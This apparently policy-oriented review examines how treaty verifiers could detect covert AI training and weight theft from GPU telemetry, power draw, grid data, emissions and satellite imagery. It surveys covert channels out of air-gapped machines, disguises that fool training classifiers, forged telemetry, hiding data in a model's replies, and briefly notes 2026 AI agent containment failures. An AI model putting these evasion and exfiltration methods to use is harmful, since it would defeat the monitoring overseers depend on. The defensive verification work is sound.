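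When the training was spread over several GPUs, the program still caught at least 99.6% of disguised cases. These cases are closer to the large runs that an agreement would cover. The GPUs must also exchange data as they train, which leaves additional traces in the readings. The largest machine in the study had only eight GPUs, so the result does not show how well the program would work on thousands.

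In the last round, the researchers designed two families after studying the inner workings of an earlier version of the program. Average detection was 43% for one, the lowest of any family, and 87% for the other. The lowest average among families from earlier rounds was 59%. Rahman and Tajdari describe the last round as a disaster scenario in which the cheat has stolen the regulator's software. A state might do that, or build a good enough copy from published research, so a verifier should not dismiss the 43% figure as unrealistic.

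#### Trusting the readings

All these results assume that the operator cannot forge the readings. At present, an operator who controls the machine could train a model while sending the verifier forged readings that look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the chip's sensors, a digital signature on each reading so that nobody could substitute or replay old data, and protection for the monitoring program.

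A small part of their study suggests a partial remedy, which is to measure power at the wall socket as well. They did this with a desktop computer for 49 of the workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its graphics card reported. With some of the disguises, the difference rose to between 180 and 230 watts because the rest of the computer was working harder, which the card's readings could not show. In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the research-funding site Manifund, Rahman acknowledges that an evader could fake the chip's telemetry and plans to repeat the work with separate sensors.

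### What energy use can prove

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as operators learn to hide other signs. In a forward pass, a network turns its input into an output. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as much computation. If a forward pass costs *F*, a training step therefore costs about

*F* + 2*F* = 3*F*.

For the same amount of text, training should use roughly three times as much energy as inference. An operator can spread the extra energy use over a longer time or reduce it by training less, but cannot train without it.

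The argument requires the verifier to know how much text the chips processed. If an operator claims to have processed a billion prompt tokens, and the chips used three times the energy expected for that number, the claim is suspect. But the operator could have claimed three billion tokens instead. The verifier would then need another way to check that the users and their requests were real, which is a task for compute accounting.

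Energy use also corresponds only loosely to the number of calculations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an Nvidia A100 used from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation, a roughly 25-fold range. Most of the variation came from the number format, since a chip uses less energy to multiply short numbers than long ones. The values being multiplied changed the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two.

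The three researchers then asked how much undeclared work could hide within this uncertainty. Suppose that a verifier knows the total energy used and accepts that *C* declared operations took place. Those operations could have cost anything from *r*₁ to *r*₂ joules each. The energy spent on cooling and other overheads is uncertain by Δ*E*, and a hidden operation costs at least *r*ₕ. The verifier cannot rule out hidden work of up to

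((*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *C* + Δ*E*) / *r*ₕ operations,

provided that the chip had enough spare time to do it.

Confirming the number format of the declared work reduced the uncertainty in its energy use to a factor of two. In the worst case, the formula's upper limit on hidden work was still 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The limit can exceed capacity because capacity here means the most the chip could do in the declared format, and hidden work might use a faster one. The limit may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. But the researchers also built pairs of runs with the same total energy, which a power meter alone could not have told apart, and in one pair the dishonest run contained hidden work equal to 41% of capacity.

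The limit would fall from 1.16 to about 0.34 if the verifier could re-run the declared work on its own hardware at the same clock speed. It would fall to 0.059 if the verifier could also assume that the card had not started cold and that the hidden work resembled the two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured. No verifier can yet reliably check another party's clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might measure it from the chip's emissions. The emissions would then make the energy accounts more precise rather than identify the workload.

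Work on estimating the size of a training run from physical readings is at an early stage. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a prototype that combines running time with power and activity readings from one small circuit board. The prototype is meant to let a verifier check the total computation used in training without seeing the developer's code or data. A treaty threshold would require such an estimate for thousands of chips, with an error small enough to tell a run just below the limit from one just above it.

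### When nothing on the machine is trustworthy

A verifier who can neither attach a sensor nor trust the chip's readings might still send the chip a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, developed four kinds of test for this situation. The first is a puzzle that many parts of the chip can work on at once, and the second is a series of steps that must be done in order. The third is a large matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates modern AI, and the fourth checks whether data is in the GPU's own fast memory.

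The verifier puts fresh random numbers into each task so that the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. A correct, prompt answer suggests that suitable hardware was available, while a slow one suggests that the chip was busy with other work or that the task ran on other hardware.

Monfared and colleagues call the results heuristic indicators of use rather than proofs. The tests can suggest that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but they may not distinguish a chip serving customers from one training a secret model, since both may be slow to reply. The tests also use computing time and power, especially the puzzles. The tests would be most useful for a cluster that the operator had promised to leave idle.

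### False alarms and base rates

The practical effect of Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false-positive rate depends on how rare cheating is. Suppose a verifier examines one reading from each of 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden training runs and 990 are not training. With 98.9% recall, the program flags about 10 forbidden jobs. It also flags about 30 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in four is real.

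In general, if *p* is the proportion of jobs that are forbidden, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the proportion of alarms that are real is

*pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to three levels of cheating.

| Forbidden jobs per 1,000 | Forbidden jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Proportion of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
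| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of alarms were correct, which was possible because about 62% of the runs were training. At a site where training was rare, most of the program's alarms would be false, even though it would classify each kind of run just as accurately.

The example also makes the verifier's task easier by assuming that no permitted job is training. If 100 of the 990 permitted jobs were registered training runs, the program should correctly flag about 99 of them, and the verifier would have to sort through about 136 alarms to find the same 10 violations. It could do so only by matching each alarm to an entry in the operator's records.

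Thirty false alarms may be acceptable if each leads only to a question that the operator can answer from its logs, but would be intolerable if each led to an inspection of a secret facility. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more disguised runs.

### What repeated measurement changes

A large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier need not decide on the basis of half a minute. Suppose that it raises an alarm only if three separate readings of a job all look like training, and that errors in those readings are independent. The false-positive rate falls to

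0.0306³ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 0.03 false alarms among the 990 permitted jobs. Recall falls only slightly, to 0.989³, or about 97%. Nearly all the alarms would then be real.

Repeated readings can also help detect disguised training. If each reading has a 43% chance of catching a run, the chance that at least one of five independent readings does so is 94%. But raising an alarm whenever any of the five is positive would increase the false-positive rate to about 14%. The verifier needs a rule that combines many weak readings while keeping the false-positive rate low.

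Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested such a rule on simulated measurements of a whole facility's power. Their method looks for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training from a single five-minute window. With the most effective disguise they tried, training went undetected in up to 73% of windows.

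They then simulated 200 full days of training with that disguise. Their rule scored each window by how unusual it was, multiplied the scores together as the day went on, and raised an alarm when the product passed a fixed limit. It caught 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

If a verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance of cheating, a quiet day under those conditions would reduce that estimate to about 1.4%. A second quiet day would provide much less evidence. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so the rule would have missed them however long the monitoring lasted. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93%, although nobody knows whether the increase would be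 as large for a leading model.

These figures come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part of the simulation themselves and did not check it against measurements, so real inference may be more regular than they assumed. They note that processing large batches of prompts could produce a rhythm similar to that of training, as could some non-AI jobs.

Repeated measurement does not remove errors of that kind. The program that labelled all of Kimpson's prompt processing as training would have made the same mistake however many readings it took. To settle such a case, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence. For instance, the operator could run the declared job again while an inspector watches, and the verifier could compare the two recordings.

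## Experiments on sending data out of air-gapped machines

A verifier who can recognise training must also check the claim that no weights are leaving the cluster. Since the late 1990s, security researchers have tested how fast a program on a disconnected computer can send data to a nearby receiver by changing the computer's emissions. Their results give a rough idea of how much could leak, although most come from tests on a single computer and none from a working AI cluster.

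The researchers generally assume that an attacker has already installed the program, that the program can read the secret, and that somebody has placed a receiver within range. These conditions would be hard for an outside thief to meet but easy for a cheating operator, which controls every machine and room in the building.

### Magnetic fields and memory signals

In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) sent data using the slowly changing magnetic field around a computer's processor, which can pass through metal that blocks radio waves. They tested desktop computers, a laptop, a server and a small embedded board. In their comparison with earlier work, they list ODINI's maximum rate as 40 bits per second and its maximum distance as 1 to 1.5 metres. These are separate maximums, so they don't necessarily mean that ODINI reached 40 bits per second at that distance.

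The detailed measurements do not support that reading. At 40 bits per second, the data arrived without errors only when the sensor was within about 5 cm of the computer. At 20 cm, 20% to 30% of the bits were wrong. At 1 metre, the researchers had to slow the transmission to 1 bit per second, and even then up to 20% of bits were wrong, depending on the computer. The 1.5-metre figure is the greatest distance at which they detected the server's magnetic signal. They also show a 21-bit test message received from the server at that distance, at 5 bits per second.

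The evidence that ODINI works through a metal cage is similarly limited. With a desktop computer inside the cage and the sensor a metre away, the team detected a steady test signal about three times as strong as the background noise. The test showed that the field escaped the cage, but not how fast it could carry data.

MAGNETO, from the same research group, used the magnetic sensor in an ordinary smartphone as the receiver. *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, lists MAGNETO's data rate as 5 bits per second.

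BitJabber sends data through radio emissions from a computer's memory, the same general source that ModelSpy used to read neural networks. With the antenna close to the computer, it sent 300,000 bits per second with an error rate below 1%. The researchers then put the computer half a metre from a 15 cm-thick concrete wall and the antenna in the office next door. In this setup, it sent 100,000 bits per second with an error rate below 0.5%. They could receive a usable signal up to about 3 metres away. Replacing a metal panel of the computer's case with glass extended this range to more than 8 metres.

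Zhan and colleagues also repeated an older experiment, GSMem, whose designers had reported an error rate of 0.087% at 1,000 bits per second. With a cheaper receiver and ordinary office interference, they measured an error rate of 4.7%. Through the wall, the rate was 38%, close to the 50% that random guessing would give, but only 5.5% with a second computer. A published rate may therefore be a poor guide to how the same method would perform with other equipment in another building.

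RAMBO, a later channel that also uses memory emissions, was slower than BitJabber. BleepingComputer reported that its range was 3 metres at its fast setting and 7 metres at its slow one, and that above 5,000 bits per second the signal was too weak compared with the noise.

### Results from 2026

MagWhisper is closer to AI hardware because it transmits from a graphics card. Xiao and Feng, who had already worked on ModelSpy, developed MagWhisper with Han. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) reports tests on three Nvidia consumer cards. A magnetic sensor up to 35 cm away received 133 bits per second, with an error rate below 1.2%. The signal also passed through a wall into the next room and out of a metal cage.

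In the long-range version, the same card sent data at the same rate to a radio antenna 14 metres away, with an error rate below 0.7%. Xiao and colleagues point out that shielding can block this version. MagWhisper's other version gets through metal but does not reach across a large room.

TrojPix is much faster. It hides data in tiny changes to the picture on a computer's screen, which alter the radio emissions from the video cable. None of 50 volunteers noticed any difference. In *TrojPix*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report a peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second at 20 metres and a maximum range of 208 metres, again in separate tests. At 208 metres, outdoors, they recovered one complete packet of data, which shows that a signal can travel that far but gives little evidence about sustained transmission.

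The most useful test for judging whether a large theft is feasible sent a 10-megabyte file over 10 metres in 41.6 seconds, or about 2 million bits per second, without errors. A concrete wall 30 cm thick made little difference at that distance. At 120 metres, about 9% of the bits were wrong before error correction. Extra shielding wrapped around the video cable did not stop the signal at 20 metres, although a cable wrap is a much weaker barrier than a sealed metal room.

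TrojPix needs a monitor connected by a video cable. Servers in a training cluster normally run without a monitor, so the likelier target would be an administrator's workstation that can read the weights. An operator could prevent this attack by blocking access to the weights from any computer with a screen, or by using the optical video links that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) mainly examines whether a data centre customer could disturb the local electricity grid by making many GPUs vary their power use together. In one demonstration, the researchers varied a GPU's work to send a 50-bit message at about 100 bits per second, and an antenna picked up every bit correctly. The antenna was designed for very short range, and the paper does not give the distance. The test shows that the idea can work, but 50 bits are too few to measure a low error rate.

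Only one of these tests used a full server rack, and it produced the slowest result of the year. In *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) ran a program on one of several servers in a rack. They measured small disturbances on the power line with a sensor plugged into a nearby socket on the same circuit. The channel carried at least 1 bit per second, but the team did not try to find the highest possible rate. They tested resistance to noise by adding artificial noise to their recordings.

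### Which channels could carry a model

The table compares these rates with the size of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. It assumes continuous transmission without errors or repeats, so real transfers would take longer. It also includes *PowerHammer* (2018), which sent data along power lines. Zhan and colleagues list that channel at 1,000 bits per second.

| Experiment | Medium | Distance | Bits per second | Added hardware, besides a receiver | Time to send the weights |
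|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODINI | Magnetic field | 5 cm | 40 | None | 440 years |
| ODINI | Magnetic field | 1 m | 1 | None | 18,000 years |
| MAGNETO | Magnetic field | Phone close by | 5 | None | 3,500 years |
| BitJabber | Radio | Antenna close by | 300,000 | None | 22 days |
| BitJabber | Radio | Next room, through concrete | 100,000 | None | 65 days |
| MagWhisper | Magnetic field | 35 cm | 133 | None | 133 years |
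| MagWhisper | Radio | 14 m | 133 | None | 133 years |
| TrojPix | Radio | 20 m | 8.1 million (peak) | Monitor and video cable, if not already present | 19 hours |
| TrojPix | Radio | 10 m | 2 million (10 MB file) | Monitor and video cable, if not already present | 3 days |
| Watt2Bit | Radio or magnetic field | Not given | 100 | None | 180 years |
| PowerHammer | Power line | Sensor on the wiring | 1,000 | None | 18 years |
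| Wolf and colleagues | Power line | Same circuit | 1 | None | 18,000 years |

Only BitJabber and TrojPix were fast enough to send the weights of such a model within a few months. Even at TrojPix's peak rate, sending a model with a trillion parameters would take more than 11 days.

The other channels matter only for much smaller secrets. MagWhisper could send a 256-bit encryption key in about two seconds, and the MagWhisper paper gives passwords and access tokens as examples. If the operator stores an encrypted copy of the weights somewhere less secure, a leaked key could be as valuable to an attacker as the weights.

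A short message can also matter if the operator is the one cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to monitor a cluster's data links, says that trying to stop every bit from escaping is probably futile. The remaining danger it describes is that the cluster could compute something in secret and send out the results in brief signals. An operator could, for instance, run a forbidden experiment and send out only the few numbers that show which design worked best. Limiting the rate of a leak would not prevent this, so the verifier would also have to check what the chips were computing.

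Sending data out of a cluster could be harder or easier than these experiments suggest. Many tests took place in ordinary offices or with other programs running, so they included some realistic interference. TrojPix still worked with three other monitors beside its target, and heavy use of the same computer weakened ODINI's signal only slightly. But tests with a few monitors don't show what would happen among thousands of servers, whose emissions could drown out a single sender. On the other hand, none of the tests had many machines send the same message together, which could produce a stronger signal.

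A dishonest operator could also exceed the rates in the table by installing a transmitter. Most of these channels are slow because the researchers used equipment that was not designed to transmit, and ordinary wireless equipment is far faster than any of them.

### Finding a hidden transmission

There is little public evidence on how reliably a monitor could detect such signals. Some of the clearest figures come from a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in order to find suspicious radio signals in secure buildings. *Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems (SCISRS)* (Kolb, 2020), a presentation to possible bidders, sets targets for contractors in each phase of the work but does not report measured results.

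| Signal | Share to detect by the final phase | Permitted false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio communication | 98% | 1% |
| Signals designed to be hard to intercept | 50% (80% for kinds met in earlier tests) | 10% |
| Signals altered or disguised as legitimate ones | 50% (80% for kinds met in earlier tests) | 10% |
| Unusual emissions from electronic equipment | 50% | 10% |

The last row is closest to the experiments described here. Its target was 80% in the first two phases and dropped to 50% in the third, when the testers could use software to produce the unusual emissions. Kolb explains that the testers would choose a mix of easy and hard signals, aiming for a success rate of about 50%. The target therefore partly reflects how hard they planned to make the test.

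If a verifier achieved those rates over a whole monitoring period, the evidence would still be weak. Suppose the verifier starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the operator is sending data out. A quiet period would lower that chance to about 6%, and an alarm would raise it to about 36%. The alarm might justify questions or an inspection, but it would more likely be false than true.

The test sites were also much easier to monitor than a hall with thousands of servers. Each was to cover 1,000 to 5,000 square feet (about 90 to 460 square metres) and have at least 40 catalogued radio sources and some shielding against outside signals.

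In *Next-Generation Radio-Frequency Monitoring in Secure Environments*, an article in the NSA's technical magazine, Nguyen, Laird and Gross (2023) explain why agencies do not record everything. They write that constantly scanning every possible frequency range would take an impractical amount of hardware and produce terabytes of data per second, too much to analyse in time to act on it. A monitor that moves from one frequency to the next can miss a short burst on a frequency it is not checking at that moment.

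The systems that US defence agencies run around the clock mainly detect Wi-Fi and similar wireless devices. They can find a forgotten phone or an unauthorised access point because those devices follow published standards. Compromising emanations are far more varied, and Nguyen and colleagues say that agencies often use equipment to detect them only when they already suspect something specific. A treaty verifier would need to search for these emanations continuously at a site where it has no particular suspicion, which these agencies mostly avoid doing.

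The researchers who built the covert channels disagree somewhat about how easy the channels would be to detect. Zhan and colleagues say that BitJabber's signal shows up clearly on a receiver tuned near the memory's clock frequency, and they recommend monitoring for it. Guri and colleagues are less hopeful about detecting ODINI. They say that software that looks for suspicious changes in a processor's workload would probably raise many false alarms, because ordinary programs cause similar changes, and that a magnetic sensor outside the computer might have the same problem. Neither team gives a false-alarm rate.

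Guri and colleagues' concern seems more relevant to an AI cluster. BitJabber's signal stood out when one desktop computer sent it in an office, but in a training hall, a monitor would have to distinguish a hidden message from the changes that legitimate AI work causes in the emissions of thousands of memory chips.

Ji and colleagues tested whether their attack on the power supply could be detected, but did not test this for the 50-bit message. A simple detection program did poorly with the power readings that data centres routinely collect. The rack-level meter they examined took only one reading a second, so it averaged away rapid changes. Detection improved substantially when they used dedicated sensors for emissions from the power line and the circuits that supply the chip. The attack was harder to detect when they hid it in a language model's training than when they used a special-purpose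 program.

Large thefts of data are easier to detect because they take longer to transmit. If a monitor has a 1% chance of noticing a transmission in any given hour, and each hour is independent, it would almost certainly catch a transfer that lasted 65 days. It would have about a 17% chance of catching one that lasted 19 hours, and almost no chance of catching a key sent in two seconds. A monitor could therefore be useful against slow theft of weights even if it missed nearly every short message, provided that its false-alarm rate was also very low.

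For added transmitters, opening the equipment may be more reliable than listening for a signal. If a fraction *p* of the servers contain a hidden device, and an inspector checks *n* servers at random and never misses one, the chance of finding at least one device is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

MIRI proposes random inspections on this basis. If 1% of servers contained a transmitter, checking 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a cheat may need only one transmitter, and if there were one among 10,000 servers, checking 300 would have only a 3% chance of finding it.

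### Routes that a radio receiver misses

An optical fibre carries data as light and gives off no useful radio signal. It can carry far more data than any of the channels in the table. MIRI notes that a fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so somebody could hide one inside almost any solid object. Hidden data can also travel through a fibre that the verifier already monitors, for example at a wavelength its equipment does not record.

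Light can also carry data out of an air-gapped machine without a fibre. The survey *Mind The Gap* (2024) describes covert channels that use indicator lights and screens. According to *PowerHammer*, researchers in 2017 used the infrared lights on security cameras to communicate with isolated networks from hundreds of metres away. A radio antenna would not detect any of these signals, but a windowless hall would block most of them.

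Power lines leave every data centre, and household adapters can send several million bits per second over such wiring. The published rates without an added device are much lower. Ji and colleagues found that a server's power supply absorbed much of the rapid variation in a GPU's power use. The backup power system also weakened fast changes, but it strengthened some slower ones. A receiver attached to the cable might therefore pick up a slow signal that an antenna at the fence would miss.

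Sound can carry data quickly when both ends have purpose-built equipment. MIRI cites experiments that sent 180,000 bits per second through 6 metres of air and 17 million bits per second through a steel block more than 6 cm thick. At the second rate, sending the 70-billion-parameter model would take about nine hours. Laboratory blocks are clean and flat, with the devices pressed firmly against them, so a floor or a row of racks would probably carry data much more slowly. Cooling pipes are another possible path because water carries both sound and electrical signals, but MIRI found few strong studies of either over long distances.

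Heat is the slowest route. In the experiment that Zhan and colleagues list, one computer sent 8 bits per hour to another beside it by warming it. At that rate, sending the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 8 million years.

A person carrying a drive can move data faster than any of these methods. Walking out with a terabyte in ten minutes averages about 13 billion bits per second, more than 1,600 times TrojPix's peak rate. Copying the data first takes extra time, but the theft needs no receiver, and the drive can be switched off on the way out.

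Finally, data can leave hidden inside data the operator is allowed to send. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists hiding messages in a model's answers and in the timing of its replies among the ways to do this. A cluster could also signal by leaving selected requests unanswered, which its operator could blame on a hardware fault. A fully isolated cluster has no live connection for this, but its operator will presumably want to take some results out, and those files could also contain hidden data.

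### Known incidents

No one is publicly known to have stolen a model's weights through a computer's emissions, though a thief who managed it would have good reason to keep quiet. Still, someone who can already run a program on the right machine would usually find it easier to copy the weights file.

Documented attacks on isolated networks mostly show how malicious software gets in. Guri and colleagues cite Turla, Red October and Fanny, hacking campaigns or tools able to infect air-gapped networks. They also describe Brutal Kangaroo, a tool WikiLeaks exposed in 2017, which infected an internet-connected computer and waited for an employee to carry a USB drive from it to an isolated computer. They wrote in 2018 that getting data back out remained a challenge.

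At least one known spying tool used radio to cross an air gap. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described COTTONMOTH, a USB connector with a radio transmitter and receiver hidden inside. It depended on added hardware, so an inspector could in principle find either the device or its signal. Its radio link was deliberate, while most of the laboratory experiments exploited stray emissions.

The known containment failures of AI agents in 2026 happened over network connections. They include the July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which the evaluator METR investigated.

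## What working data centres show from outside

Laboratory experiments on emissions have used one machine or, at most, a rack. A more direct test would be to record emissions at the fence of a working AI data centre and compare them with a log of what the chips were doing. Nobody appears to have published any measurement of radio or magnetic emissions outside an operating AI data centre. Intelligence agencies and the companies that run these sites may have made some, but the public case for recognising training from the fence still rests on calculation and laboratory work.

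The closest comparable field measurements were taken inside an ordinary server room. In November 2008 the US workplace-health agency NIOSH surveyed magnetic fields at a workplace to assess employees' exposure. The strongest fields were in the server room, where readings ranged from 0.5 to 1,000 milligauss. The survey did not relate these readings to the servers' workload.

A large data centre usually has a substation close by, so much of the magnetic field that a sensor measures at the fence could come from supply equipment instead of computers. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, cites limits of 150 to 250 milligauss at the boundary of a new substation, depending on its voltage.

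There is much better evidence about the total power these sites use. Engineers have measured it because electricity limits how many chips they can install, and because rapid changes in a large load can disturb the grid.

### How much power a cluster draws

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power use of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024). The table gives the median power for each kind of work. The last column shows that figure multiplied by 12,500, the number of such servers in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

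| What the server was doing | One server | 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.86 kW | 23 MW |
| Training an image classifier, 512 pictures at a time | 4.68 kW | 59 MW |
| Training the same classifier, 4,096 pictures at a time | 6.26 kW | 78 MW |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about pictures | 7.92 kW | 99 MW |
| Stress test of the GPUs | 7.97 kW | 100 MW |
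| Stress test of the GPUs and ordinary processors | 8.43 kW | 105 MW |

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 MW including networking, storage and cooling, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes. Meta's planning figures are slightly higher. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 150 MW site could hold 108,000 H100s, or about 139 MW per 100,000. This is the capacity a planner would reserve, which is normally more than the chips use.

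A load this large is hard to hide from the electricity supplier. The servers also draw about four times as much power when training a language model as when idle, so the supplier can tell whether the cluster is busy.

The power level does not identify the job, however. The GPU stress test, which produces nothing useful, used less than 1% more power than training the language model. Training the same image classifier took a third more power when the server processed more pictures at a time.

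Power is also only a rough guide to computing capacity. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that 150 MW could run either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, and that the GB200s would together do 1.9 times as much work. They also project that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut its power use by 17% but its performance by only 5%. A verifier who knew a site's power but not its chips could therefore misjudge its capacity by a factor of about two.

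Knowing the hardware makes estimates more accurate, but some error remains. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) predicted the power use of H100 servers from the amount of computation and the type of network being trained. Their average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on the manufacturer's power rating. An outsider would have to estimate computation from power, probably without knowing the type of network.

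In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that energy monitoring could show whether a data centre exceeds a permitted size. They caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. This kind of evidence would suit a limit on data centre size better than a limit on training, because the verifier would not need to know what the chips were doing.

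### Why training makes the power swing

Second-to-second changes in a data centre's power draw can reveal more than its average level. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, attributes these changes to the exchange of results at the end of each training step, which all the chips must complete before any can continue. A chip may draw close to its rated power while it calculates, but its draw can fall almost to the idle level during the exchange.

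Because the chips pause together, their drops in power add up. Choukse and colleagues recorded this pattern on racks of H100 servers during a large training job. Most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. They put the power swings from the largest jobs at tens or hundreds of megawatts. Power also falls when the chips stop to save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that lets the operator resume after a fault.

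The swing in power is much weaker on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues, who simulated the detection of training from a facility's power, also measured one Nvidia A100. Its draw of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts over each cycle. In their simulated cluster, which was based on published measurements of larger systems, power dropped by about 30% during each exchange. Single-chip experiments are therefore a poor guide to how visible the swing would be in a data hall.

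Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks on different chips and racks were milliseconds apart, even when all were training the same model. Differences that small would blur fast detail in the combined power but barely affect a rhythm of one cycle per second. The finding is some of the only field evidence for the expectation that combined power keeps a cluster's slow rhythm but loses the detail of each chip's work.

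The size of the swing also depends on the model and the software. In *POLCA* (2023), Patel, Choukse and colleagues trained three language models on an eight-GPU server. At the end of each step, the chips' power fell to 75% of its rated level for one model, 50% for another and 20% for the third. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a power trace from another developer's training run. Power held steady during training and dropped sharply only when the system saved checkpoints. That developer's models were relatively small. A verifier watching for a deep dip each second might have missed the run.

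### The contrast with inference

Patel and colleagues also compared clusters in commercial use at a large cloud provider. Their data are from 2023 and an older generation of chips, but they are still some of the clearest published figures on how the two kinds of work differ at this scale. The table gives power as a share of the amount provisioned for the cluster.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
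| Peak power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest spike within two seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Usual pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | A daily rise and fall, with small short-term changes |

Inference also makes a single server's power jump. A chip draws a burst of power while it reads a prompt, then settles at a lower level while it writes the answer. But users send prompts at different times, so the bursts on different servers rarely coincide and the servers' total power stays fairly smooth. That total rises and falls each day with users' waking hours. On a 130 MW site, a spike of 37.5% would be about 49 MW.

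Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, likewise reports in *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) that inference does not produce the repeated facility-wide fluctuations typical of training. Strong, regular power swings are therefore good evidence that thousands of chips are working in step, and at a known AI site, training is the most likely explanation.

The evidence is weaker for inference that does not serve people directly, because the inference cluster Patel and colleagues studied answered users who expected a quick reply. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk document processing could resemble training, and it would also lack the daily pattern.

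### What the grid records

Utilities worry about these swings because a large load that rises and falls at one of the grid's natural frequencies can cause oscillations that build up. Choukse and colleagues list slow oscillations between distant regions at less than 1 cycle per second, oscillations between neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 cycles per second, and twisting of turbine shafts from about 7 upwards. The swings they recorded overlap the first two ranges.

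According to Nvidia, the swings can cause brief rises or dips in other customers' supply voltage. A sensor elsewhere on the local network might therefore detect a training cluster without anyone entering the site. Public records of such effects are scarce. Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing, but their source is a 2019 document from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, published before clusters of the present size existed. The event they describe from it began at a faulty power plant in Florida, not a data centre.

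In that event, a disturbance of about 200 MW set off oscillations that stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. A rhythmic disturbance of the size expected from large training jobs can therefore have noticeable effects on the grid. But other equipment can also cause such a disturbance, so a verifier who detected one would still have to trace it to its source.

Engineers have documented the swings at data centres far better than their effects on the surrounding grid. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) found limited direct evidence that data centres cause the grid's protective equipment to malfunction, and few studies linking measurements at a site to wear on the lines that supply it. NERC has issued an alert calling for more study and instrumentation of large computing loads. That should produce better records, though utilities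 may not publish them.

Many existing records are also too coarse to show the rhythm of training. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Even inside Meta's data centre, the rack power supplies average their readings over one second, which smooths away most of a one-second cycle. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, averaging over one second cut detection of undisguised training from nearly 100% to 32%. Their method needed at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

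A utility's ordinary meter data would show how much power a site used and when its use rose or fell, but little about the cause. A foreign verifier might not have even this data, because the records belong to a company in the operator's country. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could get grid data through espionage or take its own measurements. Either way, the government might be unable to show this evidence to anyone else.

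### Heat and satellite images

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the cooling system has to release that heat outside. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging a promising way to find concealed data centres. They also suggest that commercial satellites, some of which can show details less than a metre across, could identify cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment.

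Satellite monitoring of data centres has precedents in nuclear monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what governments report and to plan inspections, and outside analysts have used commercial images to spot new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur test site. AI data centres are harder to identify because they can look like other data centres. Meta put its 83,000 GB200 chips in what Ardestani and colleagues call one of the company's traditional, air-cooled data centres, which has five buildings of about 30 MW each. The extra liquid cooling that the chips need is inside the racks, so it does not appear in satellite images.

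An infrared image might still show that the buildings were releasing a lot of heat. Estimating their power use from the image would require allowing for the weather and the design of the cooling system. At Meta's site, cooling power rose in summer and at times exceeded the planned level. Heat also leaves a building too slowly to preserve a rhythm of one cycle per second. Thermal images could help show that a site was running, or that it had grown over several months, but not whether it was training a model.

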